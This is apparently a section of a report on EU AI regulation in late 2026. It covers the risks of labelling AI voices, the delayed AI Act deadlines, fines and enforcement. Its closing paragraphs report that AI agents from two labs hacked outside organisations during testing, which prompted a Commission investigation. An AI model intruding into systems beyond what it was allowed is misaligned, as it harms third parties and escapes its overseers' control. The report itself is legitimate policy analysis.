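Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. In a 2020 experiment, Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news headlines carried warnings, readers believed the false headlines without warnings more. If people come to expect a warning on AI voices, a scammer who removes it could seem more believable. Labelling can still continue despite this risk, but it would be better not to tell people that an unmarked voice is real. The FTC's advice to hang up and call back does not create the same risk.

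### What applies in December 2026

The EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act, on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law postponed the high-risk duties, added new bans and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

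| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | No change |
| Disclosing chatbots and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
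| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty has applied to every cloning service on the EU market for only a few days. A company that ignores it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The maximum fine for breaking the new ban on sexual images is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

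Regulators do not appear to have fined anyone under Article 50 yet. National authorities will handle most cases, and many were late to prepare. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, though the deadline was the previous August. Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body of its kind to be fully set up, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article adds that common technical standards for the marks are still unfinished.

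The AI Office has moved faster on frontier models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

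The first real dispute over the EU's AI rules concerns hacking rather than fraud. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

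Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a product's release. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test stops being exempt once an agent is inside another company's computers, but the companies running the tests can reply that they never chose to test there. If they are right, the AI Office can regulate a model after its release but has little power over an accident in the laboratory.
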